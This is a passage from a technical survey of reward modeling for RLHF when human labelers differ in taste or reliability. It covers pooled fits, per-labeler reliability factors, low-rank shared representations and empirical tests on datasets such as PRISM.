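Pooling needs no record of who made each comparison, so it works on existing anonymous datasets and protects labelers' privacy. Pooled estimates also have low variance. Suppose 40 labelers share one reward and each judge the same close pair 10 times. The pooled estimate of the reward gap has a standard error of about 0.1, compared with 0.63 for an estimate from one labeler's answers.

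The bias is small when labelers differ only a little. If half of them prefer A by 0.5 and half by 1.5, the pooled gap is 0.94 instead of the average of 1. If half prefer B by 1 and half prefer A by 3, the pooled gap shrinks to 0.45, but A still has the higher reward.

Two theorems give conditions under which a reward fitted to pooled labels ranks responses by average reward, even when labelers differ a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this when each response has its own score and labelers' deviations from the average are independent across responses, all with the same well-behaved distribution. This excludes controversial responses, whose scores vary more across labelers than those of other responses. Aouad and colleagues prove it for linear rewards with standard Gaussian feature differences if labelers' deviations perpendicular to $\bar\theta$ are symmetrically distributed for any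 given deviation along it. Their 13-degree counterexample violates this condition because the labelers who care more about the first feature also dislike the second.

Even when pooling is biased, it can be more accurate than fitting each labeler separately if each labeler provides few labels. In the example with 40 labelers, the pooled estimate is closer to a labeler's true reward gap than an estimate from that labeler's 10 answers alone, as long as the true gap is within about 0.6 of the pooled limit.

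## Labelers who share a reward but differ in reliability

Some labels differ for reasons unrelated to what people want. Two labelers may like the same things in a response, but one reads to the end and the other skims. The usual model for this keeps a single reward and gives each labeler $u$ a *reliability factor* $\beta_u$ that multiplies every reward gap:

$$P_u(a\succ a'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\beta_u\,[R(x,a)-R(x,a')]\big).$$

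When the two responses' rewards differ by 1, a labeler with a factor of 3 picks the better response 95% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A labeler with a factor of 0 picks at random.

If all factors are positive, every labeler ranks the responses in the same order, so pooling is less harmful than when tastes differ. When each response has its own score and every labeler is equally likely to judge every pair, the pooled ranking is correct, because every labeler chooses the better response more often.

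The ranking can be wrong when careful and careless labelers judge different pairs. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and C is 2 points better than B. Labelers with a factor of 3 compare A with B and choose A 95% of the time. Labelers with a factor of 0.5 compare C with B and choose C 73% of the time. The pooled estimates of the two gaps are 3 and 1, so the fitted reward ranks A above C, although C is 1 point better. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes this error more likely.

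This problem goes away if both groups compare some of the same pairs. If the careless labelers also compare A with B, they choose A 62% of the time. Their log odds are 0.5 for A over B and 1 for C over B, so the reward gap between C and B must be twice the gap between A and B. The careful labelers' log odds for A over B are 3, so they are six times as reliable. The comparisons determine only the ratios of reward gaps and of reliability factors, because doubling every reward and halving every reliability factor leaves all choice probabilities the same.

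### A separate factor for each labeler

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, jointly estimate the rewards and one free factor per labeler. Their algorithm replaces each logistic term with a quadratic approximation, solves for the factors and the rewards in turn, and repeats. The likelihood rises at every round, but the algorithm may stop at a point other than the global maximum.

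On 250,249 judgments of which of two faces is older, this raised accuracy from 79.0% for the pooled fit to 79.2%. The dataset's creators had already removed people who failed on obvious pairs, which left little to correct. On 11,763 judgments of reading difficulty, accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.6%. The benefit was much clearer when simulated spammers were added, up to 44% of all labelers. The pooled ranking got much worse, while the researchers' ranking held up well.

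The reading data contain only about 19 judgments per person. Even if the rewards were known and the gaps between them were about 1, 19 labels would leave a standard error of about 0.5 on a factor of 1. Using a single factor for each labeler also means assuming that the labeler is equally careful about everything. Liu, Shi and Sun note in their survey that someone may judge some kinds of prompt well and others badly.

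### Reliability as a function of characteristics

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, reduce the number of unknowns by predicting reliability from a labeler's characteristics $q$, such as age, education and experience with language models:

$$\beta_\omega(q)=\psi_0(q)+\omega^\top\psi(q).$$

The functions $\psi_0$ and $\psi$ are known, and the weights $\omega$ are not. With a linear reward and $n$ comparisons in total, the joint negative log-likelihood is

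$$\ell(\theta,\omega)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma\big(\beta_\omega(q_i)\,\theta^\top z_i\big)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta_\omega(q_i)\,\theta^\top z_i)\big)\Big].$$

For fixed $\omega$, this is logistic regression with predictors $\beta_\omega(q_i)z_i$. For fixed $\theta$, it is logistic regression on $(\theta^\top z_i)\psi(q_i)$ with a known offset. The loss is therefore convex in each block of parameters, but the product of the two blocks makes it non-convex overall. For example, with a single label preferring A, the loss is 0.31 when the reward gap and the reliability factor are both 1, and also when both are $-1$. Halfway between these points, both are zero and the loss is 0.69, whereas a convex loss could not exceed 0.31 there.

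Their algorithm takes a gradient step in each block in turn, with step sizes $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac{\eta_1}n\sum_i\big(\sigma(\beta_\omega(q_i)\theta^\top z_i)-y_i\big)\beta_\omega(q_i)\,z_i,$$

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\frac{\eta_2}n\sum_i\big(\sigma(\beta_\omega(q_i)\theta^\top z_i)-y_i\big)(\theta^\top z_i)\,\psi(q_i).$$

In the first step, labelers with factors near zero have almost no influence, and a negative factor reverses a labeler's choices. The second step uses the new $\theta$. The printed algorithm omits $\psi_0$ from the factor, but the supplement's derivation includes it.

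The term $\psi_0$ separates reliability from reward. Without it, doubling $\omega$ and halving $\theta$ would leave the likelihood unchanged. The paper requires that $\psi_0$ not be zero everywhere, but $\psi_0$ must also not be a linear combination of the entries of $\psi$, or the same rescaling becomes possible. A later assumption about the information matrix rules out such a combination. Fixing the coefficient of $\psi_0$ at 1 also fixes the sign of the reward, so if $\psi_0$ is a characteristic that lowers reliability, the fitted reward has the wrong sign. A constant $\psi_0$ with centered characteristics is safer, since it requires only that the average labeler prefer better responses.

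### When the algorithm converges

Suppose the starting values of $\theta$ and $\omega$ are each within $b/\sqrt2$ of the truth, for a small enough $b$. With small enough steps and a large enough $n$, Liu, Lu and Sun prove that after $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta-1/n$,

$$\|\theta_T-\theta^*\|^2+\|\omega_T-\omega^*\|^2\le\rho^Tb^2+\frac{c_1\log(1/\delta)}{(1-\rho)n}$$

for some $\rho<1$ and a constant $c_1$. The first term is what remains of the initial error, and the second comes from label noise. The theorem treats the numbers of features and characteristics as fixed, so it doesn't show how the error grows with $d$.

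It also requires weak coupling between the blocks, measured by the mixed second derivatives of the expected loss:

$$M=\big\|\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\beta\,\theta^{*\top}z)\,\beta\,(\theta^{*\top}z)\,\psi z^\top\big]\big\|<\frac{\lambda}{6c_0}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smaller of the minimum eigenvalues of $\mathbb E[\beta^2zz^\top]$ and $\mathbb E[(\theta^{*\top}z)^2\psi\psi^\top]$. The constant $c_0$ is the reciprocal of the logistic function's slope at an upper bound on the scaled reward gap. If that bound is 5, $M$ must be below about $\lambda/900$. When $M$ is large, an error in either the reliability estimates or the reward estimate causes a large error in the other.

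$M$ is zero if developers assign pairs at random, the characteristics are centered, and all labelers are equally reliable. The theorem therefore applies best when reliability varies little, and pooling also does little harm in that case.

### Confidence intervals for rewards

If $T$ grows at least as fast as a large enough multiple of $\log n$, the estimate has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate:

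$$\sqrt n\,(\theta_T-\theta^*)\to\mathcal N(0,\tilde H^{-1}),\qquad\tilde H=H_{\theta\theta}-H_{\theta\omega}H_{\omega\omega}^{-1}H_{\omega\theta},$$

where the $H$ terms are blocks of the expected Hessian at the true parameters. The subtraction is the cost of having to estimate reliability. Replacing $\tilde H$ with its estimate from the data gives a 95% interval for a reward:

$$\theta_T^\top\phi(x,a)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,a)^\top\tilde H^{-1}\phi(x,a)}n}.$$

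The researchers tested the intervals on simulated data with three reward features. In 2,000 trials at each sample size, the parameter intervals contained the true values about 95% of the time. The reward intervals did so 92–94% of the time at $n=200$ and 95% at $n=600$. The average parameter interval was still 1.3 wide at $n=600$, although the true parameters were between 0.25 and 0.5. The runs started from random values between $-1$ and 1, so starting close to the true values may matter less in small problems than the theorem suggests.

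The language-model experiment used PRISM, with 42,306 pairs from 1,500 people and 2,048 features from OPT-1.3B. Estimated reliability was 0.28 higher for people aged 55–64 than for the baseline age group, and 0.20 higher for those somewhat familiar with language models. Fluent English added only 0.009, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.014.

These intervals look too narrow. The coefficient for men has a margin of about 0.0035. If half the labels come from men and reward gaps are typically around 1, the formula can't give a margin below about 0.027 even when every other parameter is known. The analysis also treats all pairs as independent, although each person contributed about 28 of them on average.

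Comparing two responses requires an interval for the gap between their rewards. Both estimated rewards depend on the same $\theta_T$, so their errors are correlated, and the variance of the gap should be $z^\top\tilde H^{-1}z/n$, where $z$ is the feature difference. Liu, Lu and Sun instead add the variances of the two rewards, arguing that the responses come from different language models and are therefore independent. When the two responses have nearly identical features, this sum can be large even though the variance of the gap is close to zero.

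They used the method to compare Zephyr-7B with Dolly-7B on 805 prompts, counting a tie whenever the interval for the reward gap included zero. For one prompt, the estimated rewards were 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval ran from $-1.14$ to 1.18, so it counted as a tie. With ties counted as half a win, Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, or six more wins than losses. The researchers present the comparison as a demonstration of the method rather than an evaluation of the two models.

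### Pessimistic best-of-N

*Best-of-N* sampling generates several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic version returns the one with the highest lower confidence limit:

$$\hat a(x)=\arg\max_a\left[\theta_T^\top\phi(x,a)-m\sqrt{\frac{\phi(x,a)^\top\tilde H^{-1}\phi(x,a)}n}\right].$$

This applies the earlier pessimism argument to each prompt separately, and the suboptimality again falls as $1/\sqrt n$ if the data cover the best responses. The printed bound uses the norm of the best responses' average feature vector. Because the rule chooses separately for each prompt, the argument instead justifies a bound that uses the average of the norms, which can be much larger.

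The multiplier $m$ is 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval, but the proof requires a region that contains the whole parameter vector, which takes an $m$ of about 46 with 2,048 features. The penalty also has no reference vector, so it includes uncertainty about features that all the candidate responses share.

In the experiment, Mistral-7B wrote 128 responses to each of 805 prompts, and a separate reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, scored the chosen ones.

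| Number of responses | Best-of-N | Pessimistic best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The researchers also tried three variants with other penalties, and pessimism gave the higher score in 17 of the 20 comparisons overall. The gains were at most about 3%, and the paper gives no standard errors for them. Both rules in the table did worse with 128 responses than with 40, so pessimism didn't stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Both rules used the same fitted reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether modeling reliability helped.

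### Negative factors

A labeler who misunderstands the buttons may consistently choose the worse response. Such labels are as informative as correct ones once we know to reverse them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) lets a labeler's reliability factor be negative and proves when the data determine it. Comparisons must connect all the trajectories, and the labelers must be linked through shared pairs with unequal rewards. The reward is then known up to an added constant and a scale. The scale can be negative because reversing the signs of the reward and every factor leaves the likelihood unchanged.

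Their algorithm chooses the sign of the reward that most labelers favor. It starts with a reward of zero and equal reliability factors for all labelers, so its first step moves the reward toward the majority's preferences. With three reliable labelers and one contrary labeler, it found the correct sign in all 200 simulated runs, compared with 36% when the initial rewards were large and random. With one reliable labeler and three contrary ones, it found the reversed reward every time.

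In the simulations by Liu, Lu and Sun, a labeler's reliability is $q+q^3/2+q^2/3$, with $q$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Reliability is therefore negative for half the labelers, so a majority rule could not have determined the sign. The estimate recovers the right sign because the method fixes the coefficient of $q$ at its true value of 1.

Negative factors are risky when the labelers are real people. If most labelers like long answers and a few consistently prefer short ones, the model can give those few a negative factor and count their choices as further evidence for long answers. Reversing labels makes sense when labelers are mistaken, but not when their tastes differ or, without further assumptions, when they deliberately misreport their preferences.

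### Inattention or disagreement?

With one label per pair, we often can't tell a careless labeler from one with different tastes. A labeler who agrees with the shared reward half the time may be guessing, or may care about something unrelated to it. Asking the same question again helps, because someone who guesses will repeat an answer half the time, while someone with strong preferences will nearly always repeat it. The order of the responses should change the second time, since a person who always picks the left one would also look consistent otherwise.

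Let $p_u$ be the chance that labeler $u$ picks the first response in a pair. If repeated answers are independent, labelers agree with themselves more often than with one another by exactly $2\operatorname{Var}_u(p_u)$. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If their disagreement came only from noise, equal across labelers, each labeler's repeated answers would agree at that same rate, whereas firm and opposite preferences would make them always agree. A positive gap doesn't prove that labelers differ in taste, because variation in reliability also produces one. Showing a difference in taste requires labelers whose $p_u$ lie on opposite sides of one half.

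In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Under the independence assumption, 68% corresponds to choosing the favored response 80% of the time, or a scaled reward gap of about 1.4. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a second answer of "about the same" counted as a change. Other judgments can be steadier. When people rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), no repeated rating moved by more than one point.

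*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines how consistently people rate similar items in existing datasets of numerical ratings. In PRISM, 20% of a person's ratings of nearly identical items differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, the share was 36% for prompts with similar meanings. One PRISM participant rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper argues that many such answers don't express a preference at all, and that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency because people who pass attention checks are inconsistent too. However, these results are for numerical scores, and pairwise comparisons may be more stable.

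They also object that a richer noise model would not be enough, because the less consistent raters' scores also lean in one direction. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Carelessness could produce some of this difference. Random ratings on a 100-point scale average about 50, so careless raters will look lenient whenever careful raters score most prompts above 50.

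Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between responses and then justify their choices, but in 200 cases secretly showed them the response they had rejected. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This is better evidence that they remembered their choices poorly than that they chose carelessly, since they may have considered the original label well.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) describes two kinds of careless labeler, one who sometimes answers at random and one who has a lower factor on the reward gap. Random answers cap accuracy however obvious the pair, as in Christiano and colleagues' model. With a factor of 0.5, accuracy reaches 95% at a gap of 6 and keeps rising, so very easy questions can tell the two kinds apart. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead let the chance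 of a reversed label depend on the pair, which suits prompts that confuse everyone.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among PluriHarms raters. This casts doubt on models that predict reliability from such traits. This result and the factors that Liu, Lu and Sun estimated from PRISM come from different tasks, but they can both be right if traits predict how closely people agree with the shared reward rather than how consistently they answer. The factors would then partly measure differences in taste, which a model should represent with separate rewards. Giving older labelers more weight would instead favor what older people like.

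## Estimating a separate reward for each known labeler

The most direct way to represent differences in taste is to fit a separate reward for each labeler. If we know who made each comparison, we can estimate labeler $u$'s parameter $\theta_u$ by logistic regression on their $n$ comparisons. The earlier error bound applies to each estimate $\hat\theta_u$, so its squared error is of order $d/n$ in the norm of $\Sigma_u$, the covariance of that labeler's comparisons. With $d = 1{,}000$ features and $n = 10{,}000$ comparisons per labeler, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants. Adding more labelers does not reduce this error, because each fit uses only one labeler's comparisons.

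Pooling uses everyone's labels, but it estimates a compromise instead of each labeler's own reward. An approach between pooling and separate estimation is to share across labelers only what they have in common.

### Common directions, individual weights

Suppose people differ in how much they value detail, warmth and caution in an answer, but agree on which answers are detailed, warm or cautious. Each person's reward is then a weighted sum of three common qualities. A *shared representation* extends this idea to $r$ qualities, with $r$ much smaller than $d$:

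$$\theta_u=U\alpha_u,\qquad R_u(x,a)=\alpha_u^\top U^\top\phi(x,a).$$

Here $U$ is an unknown $d\times r$ matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, and $\alpha_u$ is a list of $r$ weights for labeler $u$. When $r=1$, every labeler's parameter is a multiple of the same vector. This is the earlier model, in which labelers share a reward but differ in reliability.

Zhong and colleagues estimate $U$ and all the weights together by minimizing the joint negative log-likelihood

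$$\ell(U,\alpha)=-\frac1{nN}\sum_{u=1}^N\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_{ui}\log\sigma(\alpha_u^\top U^\top z_{ui})+(1-y_{ui})\log\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_u^\top U^\top z_{ui})\big)\Big].$$

With 1,000 labelers, 1,000 features and $r=5$, separate fits have a million unknowns and the joint fit has 9,975.

The likelihood determines each $\theta_u$ and the subspace that the columns of $U$ span, but not the columns themselves. Rotating the columns and adjusting the weights to match leaves every reward unchanged, so a column need not correspond to a quality that people would name, such as warmth.

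If $U$ were known, we could estimate each labeler's weights by logistic regression with only $r$ predictors. But $U$ must also be estimated, so the loss is not convex, as in the reliability model. The error bound applies to the exact minimum, which gradient descent may not find.

### How the error depends on the number of labelers

Zhong and colleagues first published their bound in 2024 and have since revised it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every labeler's estimate satisfies

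$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}^2\le\frac Cn\left(r^2+\frac{dr^2\log d}N+\log\frac N\delta\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The middle term is the cost of learning the shared directions, which all $N$ labelers split. The first term remains however many labelers there are, because only labeler $u$'s own comparisons show how that labeler weighs the directions. The last term is there because the guarantee covers all labelers at once, and among many labelers some will have unusually misleading data.

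The table gives the size of the bracket for $d=1{,}000$, $r=5$ and $\delta=0.05$. The last column instead gives $d+\log(N/\delta)$, the corresponding quantity for separate fits.

| Labelers | $r^2$ | $dr^2\log d/N$ | $\log(N/\delta)$ | Joint estimate | Separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 1,727 | 8 | 1,760 | 1,008 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 173 | 10 | 208 | 1,010 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 17 | 12 | 54 | 1,012 |
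| 100,000 | 25 | 2 | 15 | 41 | 1,015 |

With 1,000 labelers, the joint estimate needs about a fifth as many comparisons per labeler as separate fits to reach the same accuracy. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labelers helps much less, because most of the remaining error then comes from the labelers' own weights. The bracket falls until about 170,000 labelers, then rises very slowly with $\log N$.

With 100 labelers, the joint bound is worse than the separate one. Ignoring constants, it becomes better only when $N$ exceeds about $r^2\log d$, which is 173 here. This threshold is probably too pessimistic. Zhong and colleagues ran a simulation with 24 labelers, 24 features and $r=3$, where the threshold is 29. They used the estimated rewards to choose one policy for all the labelers. The joint estimate led to a better policy than the separate fits did at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons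 per labeler. Pooling had a large loss at every sample size.

### From the average labeler to every labeler

The proof shows where the bound is loose. It starts with the argument used for one labeler. The true and estimated parameters each lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace, so all the errors $\hat\theta_u-\theta_u$ lie in a common subspace of at most $2r$ dimensions. Label noise outside it doesn't matter. The data influence which subspace this is, so the proof covers all possible subspaces with a fine grid and bounds the noise on every grid point. This gives

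$$\frac1N\sum_{u=1}^N\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u}^2\le\frac{C}{n}\left(r+\frac{rd\log d}N+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}N\right).$$

With 1,000 labelers in the example, this bracket is about 40 instead of 208. But the average error could be small even if the error for one labeler is large, so the proof needs two more steps.

The second step uses the Davis-Kahan theorem to bound the error in the subspace. The theorem limits how far a small change in a matrix can tilt the subspace its columns span. The tilt is small if the labelers' weights are spread over all $r$ directions. If each labeler's weights have a length of about 1 and the spread is even, each direction accounts for about $1/r$ of the average squared length. The squared tilt is then at most about $r$ times the average squared error, so the factor of $r$ in the bound becomes $r^2$.

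The last step holds the estimated subspace fixed and fits one labeler's $r$ weights to that labeler's own comparisons. This adds an error of order $(r+\log(1/\delta))/n$, plus the effect of the estimated subspace's tilt from the true one. Replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/N$ makes the bound hold for all $N$ labelers at once.

Zhong and colleagues extend the method to trajectories by using differences in summed features. The printed bound for trajectories still has $r\log(N/\delta)/N$ where the bandit proof ends with $\log(N/\delta)$. The printed term can't be right for a guarantee that covers every labeler, because the largest of many independent errors grows with the number of labelers.

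### Labelers who differ enough

An even spread of weights is a strong requirement. If one of the five directions accounts for only 1% of the average squared length because few labelers care about it, the factor that multiplies the average squared error in the second step of the proof rises from 5 to about 2,500. The bound is therefore weakest when a direction matters only to a small minority. Developers could use $r=4$ instead, but the model would then leave out what that minority cares about.

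*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) shows that not every direction needs this coverage. It studies online learning with a fixed set of labelers and assumes that, for each labeler and prompt, the best response beats every other response by at least a fixed margin. A direction matters only if an error in it could change some labeler's best response. If the labelers' weights span the directions that matter, a simple greedy algorithm loses a bounded amount of reward in total, however long it runs. Otherwise, every algorithm in the class Kang considers has a loss that grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. This result depends on the fixed margin, which excludes the near-ties that are common in real comparisons.

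Joint estimation also requires a record of who made each comparison, though a pseudonym is enough. Zhong and colleagues allow a "labeler" to be an organization or community that several people represent, but those people must then share one reward.

### Nonlinear representations and new labelers

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the matrix $U$ with a general function $\psi$. The reward of a trajectory is $R_u(\tau)=\alpha_u^\top\psi(\Phi(\tau))$, where $\psi$ could be a neural network that turns the $d$ features of the trajectory into $r$ shared ones. The algorithm fits $\psi$ and all the weights $\alpha_u$ by maximum likelihood. It then computes a separate pessimistic policy for each labeler, scored relative to a reference distribution of trajectories, as Zhan and colleagues do.

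Let $C_u$ be the coverage coefficient for labeler $u$, $\gamma$ the smallest slope of the logistic function and $M$ the bracketing number of all the labelers' rewards taken together. Leaving out a term that can be made arbitrarily small, the guarantee for logistic choices is

$$J_u(\pi)-J_u(\hat\pi_u)\le c\,C_u\sqrt{\frac{r\log(M/\delta)}{\gamma^4nN}+\frac{r+\log(N/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}$$

for any target policy $\pi$. For linear representations, $\log M$ is of order $r(d+N)$ up to a logarithm, and the first term becomes $(r^2+dr^2/N)/n$, as in the bound of Zhong and colleagues. The paper defines one of its constants as the inverse of the slope but then gives the slope itself as its value for the logistic function. Using that value would remove $\gamma^4$ from the first term, which is a factor of about 8,200 when the largest reward gap is 2.

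The guarantee requires diverse weights, enough data per labeler, and a representation that is unique up to a rotation. The last condition means that two representations that give nearly the same rewards on average must also give nearly the same features, after a rotation, for every possible trajectory. Park and colleagues prove this for linear representations when the data cover every direction. It is much less plausible for neural networks, which can agree on the training data and differ on unusual trajectories.

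For a new labeler, the algorithm keeps the learned representation $\psi$ fixed and fits only that person's $r$ weights. The bound has the same two terms, with $\log(1/\delta)$ instead of $\log(N/\delta)$ because it covers one person. In the linear example with 1,000 labelers and 10,000 comparisons each, the shared part contributes about 0.02 to the squared error. If a new labeler provides 200 comparisons, estimating their weights adds about 0.04. A separate fit of all 1,000 features to those 200 comparisons would usually have no finite solution.

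Park and colleagues state the theorem for a new labeler who provides as many comparisons as each original labeler. Far fewer should be enough in the linear case, since the algorithm has already fixed the shared features and only has to fit $r$ weights to the new labels. The method still fails if the new labeler cares about something that none of the original labelers cared about. For instance, if they were all indifferent to humor, the learned features may leave it out, and no choice of weights can restore it.

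### The remaining gap

Even if developers knew the representation exactly, they would still have to learn each labeler's $r$ weights from that labeler's choices. This is the original one-labeler problem with $r$ features instead of $d$. Park and colleagues adapt the lower bound of Zhu and colleagues to show that the worst-case loss is at least of order $\Lambda\sqrt{r/n}$, where $\Lambda$ is an upper limit on the coverage coefficient. With very many labelers, the upper bound for linear representations is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{r^2/n}$, ignoring logarithms. These bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt r$ in the loss, or a factor of $r$ in the number of comparisons needed. Both papers trace this gap to an open problem in earlier work on shared representations.

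The gap remains for general representations. Park and colleagues suggest that their method is nearly optimal in this case because $\log M$ can be small, but $M$ also has to cover the weights of all $N$ labelers. So $\log M$ is at least of order $rN$ even when the representation is known, which makes the first term in the bound at least of order $r^2/n$. The gap may come from the proof rather than the estimator, because the average squared error in the proof of Zhong and colleagues has $r/n$ instead of $r^2/n$ when there are many labelers.

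Zhong and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for a single policy that serves all labelers. Their construction gives every labeler the same dataset, including the answers, so adding labelers adds no information. The bound doesn't rule out a faster rate when labelers answer independently.

### How many comparisons people provide

The theorem of Zhong and colleagues requires $n$, the smallest number of comparisons from any labeler, to be well above $d+\log(N/\delta)$. The proof uses this condition to ensure that each labeler's comparisons measure every feature about equally well. With 1,000 features, each labeler would have to make several thousand comparisons, which would already make separate fits fairly accurate. The theorem doesn't cover labelers who make only 30 comparisons, although they would benefit most from sharing.

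PRISM is one of the few public datasets that link labels to individuals. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 participants had 8,011 conversations with language models, sent 27,172 messages and scored 68,371 responses. That is about 5 conversations, 18 messages and 46 scored responses per person. The PRISM experiment described earlier had 2,048 features but only about 28 comparisons per person, so each person would have to provide about 73 times as many just for $n$ to equal $d$.

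The condition may be stricter than necessary. With $d=1{,}000$, $r=5$ and 1,000 labelers, the joint model has only about 10 unknowns per labeler, which suggests that a few dozen or a few hundred comparisons from each labeler could be enough. PRISM is small even by this count, because with $r=5$ and 2,048 features the joint model has about 17,700 unknowns, and PRISM has only 2.4 comparisons per unknown.

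Recruiting in many countries also does not guarantee the diversity that the theorem needs. The participants came from 75 countries, but *PRISM-X* (2026) notes that the sample leans toward White, Western and English-speaking people. The researchers also told the models to keep responses under 50 words, which leaves little room for people to differ in how much they like long answers.

### A test on real labelers

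Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, checked whether individual weights improve predictions. Their features were the 4,096 outputs of a pretrained reward model's last layer. They split each labeler's weights on these features into a shared part and a personal deviation, and penalized the size of both. Setting the deviations to zero gives a single reward for everyone, so comparing accuracy with and without the deviations shows how much they add.

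The experiments used PRISM and a sample of 200 people from Community Alignment, a larger dataset. The median person in that sample had 225 comparisons. On Community Alignment, the fitted model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the pretrained reward model. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, and including them did not improve accuracy even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a person's own reward predicted their choices no better than the reward of another person chosen at random.

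Separate rewards did not help new labelers either. The researchers fitted the shared part of the reward on 140 people and then learned only the deviations of 60 others. With 5 comparisons from each new labeler, this lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, and with up to 50 it was never more accurate than using the shared reward for everyone.

The method can find individual tastes when they are strong. On artificial data in which people often had opposite preferences, a person's own reward predicted 91% of choices and a single global reward predicted 52%. When Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM features, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per person. The real differences are therefore probably weaker than the artificial ones, or not linear in these features, but the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

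An earlier method, LoRe, requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and sum to one. In the same test it fitted 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of new ones, fewer than the pretrained model did. LoRe's developers had published higher accuracies but told Eldagla and colleagues that a bug in the released preprocessing had affected those numbers. Other evidence on personalization is mixed too. Kang cites two studies in which personalized methods did better than a single reward and one in which the single reward often did as well or better.

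### Predicting tastes from characteristics

If people provide too few comparisons to estimate their weights, their characteristics may help. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, use the reward

$$R(q,x,a)=q^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,a),$$

where $q$ is a list of $p$ known characteristics of the labeler, such as age and education, and $\Theta$ is an unknown $p\times d$ matrix of rank $r$. A five-year-old and a physics student can then get different explanations of what a star is, even if neither has compared any answers. The drawback is that two people with the same recorded characteristics always get the same reward.

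This form includes several earlier models. If $q$ is the number 1 for every labeler, the model reduces to the shared reward of Zhu and colleagues. If the rank is 1, a labeler's characteristics change only the scale or sign of a common reward, as in the reliability model. If $q$ is a vector with one entry per labeler, with 1 in the entry for the labeler in question and 0 in the rest, the model is that of Zhong and colleagues.

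Lee and colleagues estimate $\Theta$ by writing it as a product of two thin matrices and taking gradient steps on each in turn. They use part of the data for this and the rest to refit the model in the estimated subspaces. After rotating $\Theta$ to line up with these subspaces, they drop the block that would be zero if the subspaces were exact. The dropped part is the product of two small errors, so ignoring it costs little. The remaining $r(p+d)-r^2$ unknowns form an ordinary logistic regression, to which they apply pessimism. With $n$ comparisons in total, the loss is at most of order

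$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{r(p+d)+\log(1/\delta)}n},$$

where $C^*$ is a coverage coefficient. Without the limit on rank, the bound has $pd$ in place of $r(p+d)$.

The theorem assumes that the gradient steps start close to the true matrix. Lee and colleagues suggest starting from the unrestricted maximum likelihood estimate, which has $pd$ unknowns. With 20 characteristics, 4,096 features and $r=3$, that is 81,920 unknowns instead of 12,339, so the starting point may need far more data than the final estimate. They also say their rate matches that of Zhong and colleagues in the special case with one entry per labeler. However, their constants depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the data covariance, which shrinks as $1/N$ in that case, so the rate doesn't directly apply when the number of labelers grows.

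In simulations with 20 characteristics, 29 features and between 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons, their policy lost less reward than greedy and pessimistic policies based on the unrestricted estimate. The advantage was largest when the data covered the actions unevenly and narrowed as the true rank rose from 1 to 5.

The researchers also tested their method on PersonalLLM, a benchmark with eight responses to each of more than 10,000 prompts and scores from ten reward models. They used the ten scores as features, but drew the users' characteristics at random, constructed a low-rank $\Theta$ and simulated the choices from it. Their method again did best, and unlike the alternatives, it stayed stable when the researchers added irrelevant features. This shows that the estimator works when the low-rank model is true, but not that real people's tastes have this form.

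### Groups with few labels

Sharing might also help a minority group whose members provide few comparisons. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) assume that developers know which of $G$ groups each labeler belongs to. Their reward model has a shared linear layer with $r$ outputs, followed by a separate set of weights for each group, which are nonnegative and sum to one. They compare this method with MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward to each group. Both methods then train one policy to raise the reward of the worst-off group.

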